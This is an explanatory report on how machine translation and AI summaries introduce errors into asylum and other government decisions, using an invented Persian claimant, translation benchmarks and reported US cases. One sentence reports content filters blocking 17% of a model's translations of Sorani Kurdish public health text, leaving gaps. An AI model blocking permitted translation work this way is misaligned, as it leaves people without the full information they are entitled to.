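# Machine translation and summarization errors in high-stakes government decisions

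## How translations and summaries enter a government decision

Government officials often make decisions about people whose language they cannot read. They once relied entirely on human interpreters and translators. Governments now also use machine translation, which is software that translates text or speech, and language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to write new text in response to a request. Language models can translate and can also summarize long records. Officials then base decisions on asylum, residence, arrests, searches and military strikes partly on the software's output, sometimes without reading the original text.

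An asylum claim goes through nearly every kind of conversion before a decision, so an invented claim can illustrate the process. Leila is a schoolteacher from Shiraz, Iran, who speaks Persian and no English. She claims asylum in the United Kingdom, where the Home Office, the interior ministry, decides claims. By her account, she joined the protests that spread through Iran in September 2022, and the police summoned and detained her a few weeks later.

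### One claim from interview to appeal

At a short screening interview, Leila first explains who she is and why she came. An interpreter may join only by telephone, and the officer takes notes in English. Unless someone records the call, her Persian words are not preserved. The English notes stay in her file as the first version of her story, and a caseworker will compare every later version against them.

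The voice on the telephone is an interpreter, who works with speech, while a translator works with written text. *Cultural, linguistic and procedural barriers to access to justice* (Durdiyeva, 2026), a study of 271 immigration and asylum decisions by Britain's Upper Tribunal, makes the same distinction. Interpreting is harder to check because an interpreter hears a sentence once and must answer at the speed of conversation, while a translator can reread the page, which remains available afterwards. The Home Office also separates the two jobs. Under its *Interpreter code of conduct and guidance (accessible)* (2026), its own panel of interpreters does not translate claimants' documents, and an outside company holds the contract for written translation. The code also bars interpreters from using any form of AI during an assignment. Speech translation apps blur the distinction, since many first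 turn speech into text and then translate the text, so errors can occur at either step.

Leila also has a one-page police summons in Persian. According to the Home Office's *Asylum interviews (accessible)* (2025), claimants must supply foreign documents in English, but the translator needs no particular qualification. The interviewer may ask where the translation came from and how the claimant knows it is accurate. Leila's cousin translates the summons with an app. The Persian original still exists, so anyone who reads Persian can compare the two, but the caseworker does not read Persian.

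At the main interview, the interpreter speaks as Leila ("I attended a demonstration"), must stay as close to word for word as English allows, and may not summarize. But when UNHCR, the United Nations refugee agency, audited British interviews in late 2024 and early 2025 for *Asylum Interviews in the UK* (2026), it found interpreting problems in half of the interviews it observed, including interpreters who summarized answers, according to EIN's *UNHCR publishes audit of Home Office asylum interviews, calls for improvements*. The officer types the English during the interview, and the Home Office's instructions provide for cases where the officer has summarized a very long answer. The transcript may therefore include changes to Leila's answers by both the interpreter and the officer.

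A Persian speaker interviewed by the Home Office gets a copy of the transcript in English. The Persian is kept in the audio recording, which the Home Office will post to her on a USB stick if she asks. During the interview, the officer must refuse any request to play the recording back and should read the transcript to her only in exceptional circumstances. In some prisons, officers cannot bring in electronic devices, so they write the record by hand and there is no audio recording.

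European Union rules better protect asylum applicants' original words. The EU asylum agency's *Practical Guide on the Audio Recording of Personal Interviews* (EUAA, 2025) explains that an authority relying on a transcript of the recording must inform the applicant of its entire content, through an interpreter where necessary, and let her correct wrong translations before the decision. If doubt remains, the recording prevails, and preferably a different interpreter listens to it. The transcript still contains only the interpreter's version of her answers. If she uses sign language, so does the audio recording, and the file has no record of her own words.

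Leila's transcript may run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office now uses a language model to summarize such transcripts for caseworkers, a practice it tested in 2024 and described in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). The pilot summaries did not show where in the transcript a statement came from. The source text at this step is the English transcript, so the caseworker could check the summary against it line by line. According to *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a June 2026 briefing by the British digital-rights organization Open Rights Group, caseworkers have no duty to do so, and applicants cannot see or correct the summary.

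If the Home Office refuses Leila, her decision letter comes only in English, or at least it did in 2019, when the chief inspector of borders examined the system for *An inspection of the Home Office's use of language services* (Bolt, 2020). She needs another translation to learn which of her statements the refusal relies on. She can then appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, where a new interpreter puts her evidence into English for a judge. Interpreters told Durdiyeva that these judges often ask them for the gist of what someone has said. The Upper Tribunal, the next court up, looks for errors of law.

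### How the software produces its text

Machine translation programs and language models share a basic method. The software splits text into words or parts of words. A network of millions or billions of adjustable numbers then computes how likely each piece in its vocabulary is to come next, given the source text and the output so far. The software adds a likely piece and repeats the computation. During training, developers adjust the numbers until the network assigns high probability to the words that people actually wrote, which for translation means documents that exist in two languages. This training makes the output grammatical and natural, but no step in the basic procedure compares the finished sentence with the source. When a speaker uses a dialect word that was rare in the training text, the source affects the probabilities only weakly, and the software produces a fluent sentence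 from words that usually appear in similar contexts. Developers can add a checking step, and some newer models revise their drafts, but these checks rely on the same kind of estimate. Because the wrong sentence is fluent, its wording does not alert the reader to the error, as clumsy wording would. The risk is greatest in low-resource languages, such as Pashto or Tigrinya, which have little digital text for training.

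### Types of error

The examples in this table all come from Leila's invented file.

| Error | Definition | Correct meaning of the source | English output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong word | A word with a different meaning replaces the right one | "Officers detained me." | "Officers stopped me." |
| Wrong pronoun | The output has the wrong person | "She reported me." | "He reported me." |
| Wrong time | The output has the wrong date, tense or order of events | Summons of 7 October 2022 | Summons of 15 July 2022 |
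| Omission | Something that matters in the source text is missing | "They released me after my father pledged his house." | "They released me." |
| Fabrication (often called hallucination) | The output contains something that is not in the source text | "They held me for two nights." | "They held me for two nights in a Tehran prison." |
| Lost uncertainty | A sign of doubt disappears | "Perhaps three men came." | "Three men came." |

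Two of these errors have simple causes. Persian has one pronoun, *u*, for both "he" and "she", so an English translation has to use one or the other even if the source text doesn't show which is meant. The date on the summons is 1401/07/15 in the Iranian calendar, whose seventh month begins in late September. Software that reads the seventh month as July dates the summons two months before the protests that Leila says led to it. A caseworker who trusts the translation will think that either the summons or the story is false. The missing "perhaps" can cause trouble later. If Leila says at her appeal that there may have been four men, she will contradict a statement she never made. Decisions about whether to believe an applicant are called credibility findings, and they often depend on whether her accounts agree.

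People make the same errors. In one appeal that Durdiyeva examined, a judge had held it against an applicant that his witness statement said a mother had "beaten" her daughter. The Upper Tribunal judge found that the word need not mean a serious assault and that the lost nuance should not count against the applicant.

Omission is the hardest of the six errors to find in a summary. A reader who doubts the mention of the Tehran prison can search the transcript for it, but nothing in the summary prompts a search for the pledged house. Only someone who reads the whole transcript will notice that it is missing. Summaries are also meant to leave things out, so an omission is an error only if it matters to the decision, and that may not become clear until the refusal letter arrives.

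### When an error changes the outcome

Most errors change nothing. For one to change the outcome of a case, four conditions must hold. The text contains an error. The error is material, meaning that it could change the decision made from the text. No one catches it before the decision. And no appeal corrects it afterwards. The chance of a wrong outcome is the product of the four probabilities, each of them conditional on the ones before:

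P(wrong outcome) = P(error) × P(material, given an error) × P(not caught, given a material error) × P(not corrected on appeal, given an uncaught material error)

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 files, 200 contain an error, and 40 of those errors are material. If human review misses half of the material errors and appeals correct a quarter of those missed, 15 people, or 1.5%, get the wrong outcome. A tool with errors in only 2% of files would give 20 people the wrong outcome if all its errors were material and nobody checked or appealed. An error rate alone is therefore a poor measure of a system's danger to the people whose files it handles.

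Published figures usually cover only the first factor. The Home Office removed 9% of the summaries from its pilot because they were inaccurate or incomplete, but it did not publish how many of those flaws could have altered a decision. Figures for the later factors tend to combine language errors with other causes. Between 2016–17 and 2018–19, claimants appealed against 40,584 asylum decisions and won 40.8% of the appeals, but when Bolt asked how many appeals had cited language problems, the Home Office could not say. EIN reports that UNHCR puts the share of refusals overturned on appeal in 2025 at between 36% and 43%, also for all reasons. Even an accurate overall success rate for appeals would not serve as the fourth factor, because a judge who corrects a misapplied rule may still overlook a mistranslated date.

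Durdiyeva's cases show the second and fourth conditions failing. In one, an applicant blamed language barriers for the discrepancies between his interviews. The Upper Tribunal did not reject the explanation, but it found that the discrepancies had not changed the result, and the refusal stood. In another, a man said he had been shot in the shoulder. The judge disbelieved him because his doctor's notes recorded only a "traumatic injury", a difference the man attributed to language and interpretation. The Upper Tribunal found that the judge had wrongly assessed the man's credibility and the expert evidence, and it kept none of the earlier findings.

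Errors can also favor the claimant. UNHCR's auditors saw a real risk of both wrongful refusals and wrongful grants. A person who wins because of a mistranslation has no reason to appeal, so appeals, the fourth safeguard, rarely catch these errors.

### Who can catch an error

A bilingual reader who compares the source text with the output can find every type of error in the table. Leila's adviser may bring an interpreter to the interview for this purpose. If the two interpreters disagree and cannot settle it, the officer must follow the Home Office's interpreter, unless the other can show similar expertise. Any careful reader of English can check the summary of an English transcript in the same way.

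A reader who doesn't know the source language can spot contradictions and impossible dates in a translation but can't tell whether they come from the translation or the original. Organizations that gave evidence to Bolt said interpreters' mistakes commonly became "inconsistencies" in the applicant's account, which the Home Office then used as grounds for refusal. An interviewer could avoid this by asking the applicant about the discrepancy, but 27 of the 60 interviews that UNHCR's auditors observed or reviewed ended with credibility issues unresolved, and in 17 of those cases the Home Office decided without a further interview.

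A dip sample is a small selection of finished work checked for quality. It estimates how often errors occur, but protects only the few people whose files are checked. Specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries that the Home Office's tool generated from April to July 2026, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. The National Audit Office, which audits British government spending, reported in December 2025 that 42% of sampled asylum decisions had "significant or fail errors", according to AIDA's *Regular procedure*, a guide to the British asylum system. That figure covers errors of every kind. Reviewers who read only the decision and the summary will not notice a sentence missing from the summary.

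The affected person knows what she meant, but she can use that knowledge to challenge an error only if she has a copy of the output, a way to read it and the confidence to object. Durdiyeva describes a Sudanese applicant in a dispute over his age who had signed a form confirming that he understood the interpreter. He later testified that the interpreter had wrongly said his whole family lived in one tent, and that he had not complained because he did not know he could. The judge dismissed the complaint as lacking substance. In a different case, the Upper Tribunal faulted a judge for relying on an applicant's assurance that he was happy with the interpreting, when the judge had already accepted that the man was illiterate and spoke no English.

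The court is the last stage, and it depends heavily on what the parties bring to it. In one case, the Upper Tribunal held that an applicant could not call the result unfair because his lawyer had not questioned him again about the interpreting at the hearing. In another, it ruled that a man should not bear responsibility for a mistake made by a translation company his lawyers had hired. In Leila's case, someone has to order a new translation of the summons before the hearing, because a judge who reads "15 July 2022" in good English has no reason to suspect a calendar error.

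## Tests of how accurate machine translations and AI summaries are

Researchers test a program by running it on hundreds or thousands of sentences, scoring the output and reporting an average. These averages come from other texts, so a caseworker who doubts the translation of a summons has no error rate for that page. How useful the average is for judging a government file depends partly on how the researchers scored the output.

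### Word overlap and learned scores

BLEU, which dates from 2002, is the oldest score still in common use. A program compares the machine's output with a person's translation of the same sentences, called the reference. It calculates the share of the output's words that also appear in the reference, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words. The score is the geometric mean of those four shares, multiplied by 100, with a penalty for output shorter than the reference.

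Suppose Leila writes in Persian about her release from detention. The reference is "They released me after my father pledged his house", and the software produces "They released me after my father sold his house". Eight of the nine words match, along with six of the eight pairs, four of the seven runs of three and three of the six runs of four:

BLEU = 100 × (8/9 × 6/8 × 4/7 × 3/6)^(1/4) ≈ 66

*Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (Bansal, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) uses Google's published rule of thumb for reading BLEU scores, which describes 30 to 40 as understandable to good and anything above 60 as often better than human work. Yet this translation wrongly says the father sold the house, and if Leila testifies that her parents still live there, she will contradict her own statement. "They let me go once Dad had put up his home as security" is accurate but scores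 0, because it shares no two consecutive words with the reference. Such misleading scores partly cancel out over thousands of sentences, so BLEU can help to compare two programs on the same test, but it can't show whether a particular sentence is right.

A related score, chrF++, also counts matching runs of characters, so it penalizes differences in word endings and spelling less. It is therefore common in tests of low-resource languages. The organizers of AmericasNLP 2026, a contest for Indigenous languages of the Americas, use it for the first stage of their ranking, according to *Retrieval-Augmented Long-Context Translation for Cultural Image Captioning* (2026).

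COMET, first released in 2020, is a neural network that predicts the score a person would give a translation instead of counting matches. Its developers trained it on translations that people had scored. It uses the source sentence, the output and a reference, and can treat "put up his home as security" as equivalent to "pledged his house". Its estimates are less dependable for languages and subjects that were rare in the training examples. Of the asylum languages that Bansal and colleagues tested, COMET covers Arabic, Persian and Pashto but neither Dari nor Tigrinya. Google's translations into English scored 0.875 from Pashto and 0.835 from French, although far more French than Pashto text exists for training. A COMET score in one language is therefore a poor guide to quality in another.

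Language models can also score translations, and their scores now correlate better with human ones than BLEU or COMET scores do. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by the Chinese company Tencent on its own translation models, compares automatic scores with human ones from this year's Conference on Machine Translation. On single passages, the correlation with human scores was 0.57 for a version of BLEU, 0.61 for a 2022 version of COMET and about 0.74 for the best language models, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Quality estimation, which means scoring a translation without a reference to compare it with, could help reviewers of real files. An older COMET model reached only 0.43 this way, but the best language models also worked without a reference.

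### Errors marked by hand

People do the most detailed scoring. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark each error in the output and give it a category and a severity, according to the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026). A formula then adds up the penalties, most commonly 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major error and 0.1 for a minor punctuation error. Critical errors, such as untranslated text, generally add 25 points, according to *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?* (2025).

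Suppose the software translates Leila's sentence as "They released me after two night because my father sold his house". A translator marks "two night" as a minor grammar error (1 point) and "sold" as a major mistranslation (5 points), so the sentence scores −6. A sentence with six clumsy but harmless word choices also scores −6. An official needs to know how many major accuracy errors a program makes, and a table of total scores doesn't show that.

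Even a count of major errors is only a rough guide to how many errors could affect a decision, because the translator who marks the test doesn't know what any decision will depend on. A wrong month is a 5-point error in both a travel article and a police summons.

Raters also disagree with one another. Tencent asked ten professional annotators to score the same 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100, and the ten scores for each translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. Agreement drops sharply when people mark individual errors instead of giving one overall score, and again for low-resource languages, according to *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026). Averaging over hundreds of passages removes much of this noise, so an average is more reliable than one rater's judgment of one document.

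### The yearly Conference on Machine Translation

The Conference on Machine Translation, known as WMT, runs the field's main public comparison. In 2025 it covered 60 systems, as Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. For most of the 16 language pairs with human evaluation, bilingual raters marked minor and major errors and then scored each passage, usually a paragraph, from 0 to 100. Each passage was scored twice, which gave roughly 330 to 450 scores per system. The organizers mixed human translations in with the machine output:

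| English into | Human translation | Best system |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 (GPT-4.1) |
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

Human translations reached the top group in only 6 of the 15 language pairs that had them. Kocmi and colleagues caution that their translators were professionals but did not necessarily check their work as thoroughly as sworn translators do. Earlier human references also had many errors. In the MQM marks from 2022 to 2024, *REBEAL* (2026) finds at least one marked error in 18.6% to 86.7% of reference passages, depending on the language pair. A test that finds a program equal to a human translator is therefore comparing it with a professional's fairly ordinary work.

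None of the 16 pairs had English as the target language, so these results apply better to a decision letter that an applicant translates out of English than to a statement that a caseworker reads in English translation. The 2025 list included English into Persian, but only for automatic scoring.

Automatic scores can badly mislead buyers of machine translation. In 2025, Tencent's entry, Shy-hunyuan-MT, ranked first on automatic scores for translation into Egyptian Arabic, but human raters gave it 3.2 out of 100. Many systems had written Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, instead of the Egyptian dialect the task called for. Kocmi and colleagues note that automatic scores that ignore the requested language are likely to miss this failure. Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers had also used automatic scores to train it, which probably raised its automatic rank in other languages too.

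Speech was the hardest material. The organizers took clips of 30 to 50 seconds from YouTube and supplied automatic transcripts, which contained errors. The top system scored 71.0 on speech and 96.8 on fiction when translating into Estonian, and 77.0 and 94.8 into Russian. Part of the gap arose because the organizers deliberately picked difficult passages for speech but not for fiction. The clips came from published videos, and a frightened person speaking dialect on a poor telephone line would probably be harder to transcribe.

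The 2026 conference changed the comparison with people by using reference translations that are machine output, which either people have corrected or software has selected and reviewed (WMT, 2026). *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranks the entries using a language-model judge. Machine translations corrected by people had the best average rank, 1.3, while human translations from scratch averaged 13.3, in the middle of the table. Correcting a machine draft may produce better work than starting from nothing, or the judge may prefer wording that stays close to the source, as corrected machine output tends to do. Human scores would be needed to determine which explanation is right.

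Tencent used two language models as judges to score current systems on 20 of the 2026 language pairs. GPT-6.1 Sol received 89.5 out of 100, Claude Opus 5.5 received 89.2 and Microsoft Translator received 66.5. The highest score, 92.6, went to a DeepSeek model that was also one of the judges. On a separate set of 5,000 samples of real-world text, the judges found at least one mistranslation in 31.8% of the outputs of Tencent's best model and an omission or addition in 5.5%, down from 56.0% and 21.2% for the previous model, released earlier in 2026. Most of the new model's errors are probably small, since only 2.2% of its outputs scored below 60.

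### Pashto, Dari, Arabic and Tigrinya

Many asylum applicants speak languages that the yearly conference has rarely covered. In May and June 2026, Bansal and colleagues tested machine translation for several of these languages, using 2,100 sentences about the COVID-19 pandemic. The table gives BLEU scores for translation into English and the best score any system got for translation from English.

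| Language | Microsoft | Google | GPT-5.4 | Gemini | Claude | Best from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 44.9 | 45.4 | 44.6 | 46.6 | 40.4 | 33.2 |
| Persian | 39.4 | 43.8 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 36.0 | 29.9 |
| Pashto | 32.4 | 43.5 | 40.6 | 41.3 | 32.8 | 24.6 |
| Dari | 37.7 | 42.0 | 38.9 | 40.8 | 34.7 | 22.5 |
| Tigrinya (Ethiopian) | 27.6 | 29.6 | 31.2 | 31.4 | 21.8 | 6.7 |
| Tigrinya (Eritrean) | 22.6 | 24.5 | 25.9 | 27.4 | 17.5 | 6.2 |

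By the rule of thumb for BLEU scores, translations from Pashto and Dari into English are good, translations from Eritrean Tigrinya convey the gist with serious grammatical errors, and translations into Tigrinya are almost useless. An Eritrean who uses an app to translate an English refusal letter may learn very little from the translation. BLEU scores are only roughly comparable between languages. The strongest models available in late 2026 would probably do better, because the tests used cheaper models (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5) and GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning switched off.

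The test material is also easier than an asylum file in one important respect. The sentences were originally in English, and translators put them into Pashto, Tigrinya and the other languages before the software translated them back. WMT's organizers avoid such texts because they distort the scores. Only 104 of the 2,100 sentences were from conversations, all between doctors and patients, and the systems scored lower on these. From Persian into English, Google scored 25 on conversation and 46 on scientific medical text, and every other system also did worse on conversation. Short spoken sentences give BLEU fewer runs of words to match, which may explain part of the difference, and 104 sentences is a small sample. But an asylum interview transcript resembles the conversations more than the journal articles.

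Bansal and colleagues also had four people compare a small part of the English output with the reference and rate sentences as critical if they were incomprehensible or misleading. Among 168 sentences translated from Eritrean Tigrinya, 6.6% of Gemini's and 11.3% of Microsoft's were rated critical. The rate was 7.1% for both systems from Lingala, a language of the two Congos. From Dinka, a language of South Sudan, the raters' figures for Gemini ranged from 38% to 60%. The raters saw only the English, so they couldn't catch errors in the reference. Some of the bad translations were readable. In one from Lingala, Gemini wrote that Pakistan planned to launch a person into space with China, but the reference was about Pakistan's refusal to evacuate its citizens from China.

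OpenAI's content filters blocked 17% of GPT-5.4's output when it translated public health information from Sorani Kurdish, leaving gaps where sentences should have been. Filters may block more of asylum statements, which can describe torture and rape. A tool's performance can also drop without warning. Google's BLEU score for Somali into English fell from 37.6 in 2023 to 20.0 in 2025, then rose to 39.7 in 2026. An agency that tested Google's tool in 2023 and relied on the result in 2025 would have been using a much worse translator without knowing it.

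### Legal text

Legal wording does not seem especially hard for current systems. On the 500 legal samples in Tencent's real-world set, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 93.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 93.4, each a little above its average across all ten subjects. Language models assigned these scores, and contracts or statutes use more standard phrasing than an applicant's account of an arrest.

How researchers weight legal errors also affects what a score means. *TransLaw* (2025), a benchmark of Hong Kong court judgments, combines human ratings of accuracy of legal meaning (weight 0.6), coherence (0.3) and style (0.1). A translation with half marks for accuracy and full marks for the other two would still score 70 out of 100. Under the stricter scoring guide in *SwiLTra-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of Swiss legal translation, a translation whose major errors affect the legal meaning can score only 0.1 to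 0.3 out of 1. Scorers are also asked to flag omissions and additions that affect the legal meaning. This approach is closer to what a court needs, because good style can't compensate for errors in legal meaning.

### From an error per sentence to an error per document

Most tests count errors by sentence or paragraph, but an official decides on a whole file. If each sentence has probability p of containing a meaning-changing error, and errors in different sentences are independent, then a document of n sentences has at least one such error with probability

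P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The term (1 − p)^n is the chance that every sentence is free of errors. For a statement of 200 sentences and an error rate of 1% per sentence, it is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one error is about 87%. At an error rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one error is still about 18%. To bring that chance below 5%, the software would have to make fewer than one such error in about 3,900 sentences.

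Bansal and colleagues measured much higher rates for Eritrean Tigrinya. Even a short statement of 20 sentences would have a roughly three in four chance of at least one critical error at Gemini's rate, and nine in ten at Microsoft's.

Real errors tend to cluster. Software that misreads a dialect word tends to misread it every time, and one speaker's accent affects a whole recording. Suppose the 1% average comes entirely from one file in twenty, in which a speaker's dialect causes errors in 20% of the sentences. Then about 5% of the files contain an error, compared with 87% if errors were independent. Each affected file has about 40 wrong sentences, though the average across all files is still two. Most applicants are therefore unaffected, and the harm is concentrated on speakers of the same dialect, who are likely to come from the same region and may have similar claims.

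Small tests cannot show that error rates are low enough for long documents. If raters find no errors in n sentences, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Three of the four raters who checked 42 Hindi sentences found no critical error from either system, which is compatible with a true rate of about 7%. To show that a program makes meaning-changing errors in fewer than 0.1% of sentences, a tester needs about 3,000 sentences with no such error, all from the kind of text the agency handles.

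### Summaries

Fabrication is fairly simple to measure in a summary. A checker looks in the source text for support for each statement in the summary and counts the statements that have none.

Testers have no such fixed list for omissions, because a summary is meant to leave things out and they must first decide which parts matter. Suppose Leila's transcript contains 400 statements. One assessor lists 20 that the summary should include and finds 16 of them, a score of 80%. A stricter assessor of the same summary lists 32, including the pledged house, and finds 20 of them, or 63%. A low omission rate may therefore mean a good summary or a short list, and a reader can't tell which without seeing the list. A figure based on noticed faults, such as the 9% of pilot summaries that the Home Office removed, probably undercounts omissions because they are hard to notice without such a list.

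In early 2024 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, which regulates companies and financial markets, compared summaries by its staff with those of a language model, Meta's Llama 2. Both had to summarize what five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry contained about the regulator, including any recommendations. Assessors who didn't know which summaries were which gave the staff 81% of the available marks and the model 47%. They said the model's summaries missed nuance and context and sometimes stressed minor points. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so its score is no guide to current software. The trial's design is still worth copying, because the regulator used real government documents and blind scoring, and decided in advance what a summary had to contain.

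A summary can also distort a text by broadening its conclusions, even if it invents or omits no events. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. They looked for conclusions broader than the original, such as a claim about patients in general based on a result about the patients in one trial. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B broadened conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in the language models' summaries as in summaries written by people. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies did not solve the problem.

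Those percentages apply to scientific articles and to models that newer ones have since replaced, so they are not error rates for case files. But the same kind of change could easily occur in a case file. For example, "Two officers hit me at the station" might become "The applicant experiences police violence". A caseworker could then ask Leila about other incidents and, when she says there were none, treat that as an inconsistency.

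Some foreign-language statements are machine-translated and then summarized by AI. Suppose the translation preserves a given fact 98% of the time and the summary keeps it 90% of the time. If the two steps fail independently, the fact reaches the caseworker about 88% of the time (0.98 × 0.90).

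## Asylum statements translated by machine

The most widely retold machine translation error in an American asylum case involves a single pronoun. The account comes from Uma Mirkhail, who translates Afghan languages for Respond Crisis Translation, a coalition of more than 2,500 translators and interpreters who help migrants. The technology news site Rest of World published it in *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023).

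### From "I" to "we"

A Pashto-speaking woman who fled Afghanistan sought asylum in the United States. In her first interviews, she said she had gone through a particular event alone. An automated tool translated the written statement in her application and changed "I" to "we", so in English she appeared to have been with other people. The judge considered the discrepancy serious enough to reject her claim. In 2020, after the denial, Mirkhail reviewed the documents and found that the software had caused the discrepancy.

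Pashto grammar might explain how software could make this mistake. In a past-tense sentence with an object, such as "I hid the papers", a speaker can drop the pronoun and mark the subject with a short particle, *me* for "I" or *mo* for "we". In Pashto script, the two particles differ by one letter. An account of an escape may contain dozens of these particles, and a program that gets the first one wrong may well repeat the mistake, which would keep the English consistent.

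An Afghan woman whose affidavit had every "I" changed to "we" seems to have won her case in the end. Respond Crisis Translation's *The Guardian on Respond's language rights interventions* lists hers among the cases that succeeded only because the group's translators stepped in. The group does not say how long that took, or whether she won on appeal or through a new application.

Later accounts of the case differ. In *The Automation of Deportation?*, a law review survey, Browning (2025), a retired Texas judge, writes that the speaker used Dari, the Afghan variety of Persian. Respond Crisis Translation's *AI Machine Translation Jeopardizing Afghan Asylum Claims* mentions at least one Afghan refugee rejected "in the past year" because of machine errors. That timing fits poorly with a discovery in 2020, so this may be someone else. None of these accounts names the court, the tool or the person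 who ran it, and all of them trace back to one organization, which campaigns against replacing translators with software. However, Mirkhail had seen the documents, and a wrong pronoun is an ordinary translation error. Her account is good evidence that such an error can make someone lose a case, but it can't show how often that happens.

### Why small inconsistencies matter

Comparing an applicant's accounts matters so much because few asylum seekers can document what happened to them. Before 2005, some American appeals courts limited judges' use of inconsistencies. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, held that a judge could disbelieve an applicant because of inconsistencies only if they went to the heart of the claim. The REAL ID Act of 2005 removed that limit. Under current law, reproduced in WomensLaw's *INA § 208 (8 USC § 1158)*, a judge may base a credibility finding on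 any inconsistency or inaccuracy, whether or not it "goes to the heart of the applicant's claim". In *Hong Li v. Garland* (2021), a decision excerpted by the legal research company Alexi, the Ninth Circuit repeated its earlier view that the new wording "totally demolish[es]" the old argument.

One Nepali applicant, Sherpa, said that Maoists had threatened her, attacked her husband and killed her father. The Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York and two neighboring states, accepted the finding that she was not credible, according to the decision on FindLaw. One discrepancy was whether she had burned the first threatening letter. The appeals court overturns the hearing judge's finding only if no reasonable person could have reached it, so an applicant who discovers a translation error after the hearing usually needs new evidence to undo its effect.

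Under the law, a translation error that changes a month or a number of people can now count against an applicant even if it has little to do with the danger she faces. The law also lets a single error do more damage when she has told her story several times. If her file holds an interview record, an application form, a written declaration and court testimony, a mistranslated date in the declaration contradicts the other three accounts, which can look like a pattern of unreliability.

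The law leaves room for a translation to explain an inconsistency. A judge "may" rely on an inconsistency but does not have to, and must consider all the circumstances, including those in which the applicant made each statement. In a dissent in the Ninth Circuit's *Yi Ding v. Mukasey* (2008), Judge Thomas argued that minor inconsistencies were a poor reason to think the applicant was lying, "especially given that her words are chosen by a translator". He was relying on the older rule, and even under that rule the majority disagreed. An applicant can make the same argument today, but only if someone has noticed that the translation might be at fault.

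### The translator's certificate

The main American safeguard against bad written translations is a certification signed by the translator. Under the regulation in eCFR's *Translation of documents*, anyone who files a foreign-language document in immigration court must attach an English translation and this certification. In it, the translator must state that they are competent and that the translation is "true and accurate" to the best of their abilities. The *Immigration Court Practice Manual*, issued by the Justice Department's Executive Office for Immigration Review (EOIR), which runs the courts, also requires the translator's address and telephone number. U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides applications outside the courts, has a similar rule. As quoted in CitizenPath's *USCIS Certified Translation Explained*, it requires a full translation that the translator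 has certified as complete and accurate.

Translators can certify their work in these cases without having passed an examination. Anyone fluent in both languages can sign for USCIS, including a relative, according to an August guide by Documented (2025), a New York news site for immigrants. The court's template, EOIR's *Sample Certificate of Translation* (2008), has blanks for the translator's name, the language and the documents. Leila's cousin, who translated her police summons with an app, could fill it in if he is fluent in both languages.

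The translator's certificate helps if the person who signs it has read both texts. It also gives a judge or opposing lawyer someone to call. But translators judge their own competence, and the rules require no second reader. A bilingual person in a hurry may skim a fluent machine translation and sign. Someone who knows only one of the languages cannot honestly sign, but the court has no routine way to find out, because the English text looks the same whether or not the signer knows both.

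The manual has a stronger rule for declarations written directly in English for people who aren't fluent. Before the applicant signs, an interpreter must read her the text in a language she understands and certify that the interpretation was accurate. The reading works as a back-translation, which puts the output back into the original language to check whether the meaning changed. It would probably have exposed the wrong pronoun in the Pashto case, since the woman would have heard that she had companions. But if she wrote her statement in Pashto and someone translated it afterwards, the manual required only the translator's certificate. She would have signed a correct Pashto text and might never have heard the English that the judge read.

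A footnote in EOIR's memo *Language Access in Immigration Court* (2023) described Google Translate and similar services as "not sufficiently accurate" for official documents or sworn statements, and instructed judges not to recommend them. A new acting director withdrew the whole memo in *Cancellation of Director's Memorandum 23-02* (2025). She objected to its tone, its instructions about deadlines and the idea that judges should learn about the libraries in detention centers, but did not dispute the footnote. The certificate rule remained in force.

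### Other reported errors

Respond Crisis Translation is also the source for most of the other well-known examples. In one, a woman seeking asylum from domestic violence wrote about abuse by "mi jefe", which is Spanish for "my boss" but also slang for "my father". The translation had "my boss", and she was initially denied asylum. The error was serious because abuse by an employer and abuse by a parent can be different claims in asylum law. The group says she too won after its translators intervened. Spanish is among the languages with the most training text, but software given too little of the surrounding story will use the more common, literal meaning.

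"Carlos", a pseudonym, fled gang violence in Brazil after his son's murder and spent six months in immigration detention in Calexico, California. He speaks Portuguese and cannot read. To complete his asylum form, he spoke into a tablet and an app translated his words, according to a 2023 article by Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site. Browning adds that the detention center's staff, who knew only English and Spanish, tried to help, and that the app could not handle his regional dialect. On the form, his home city, Belo Horizonte, became "beautiful horizon". Part of his account came out as "THE GANGUE DO BURACAO TO SHOOT DEAD MY SON", with the gang's name, *Gangue do Buracão* ("the Buracão gang"), left untranslated.

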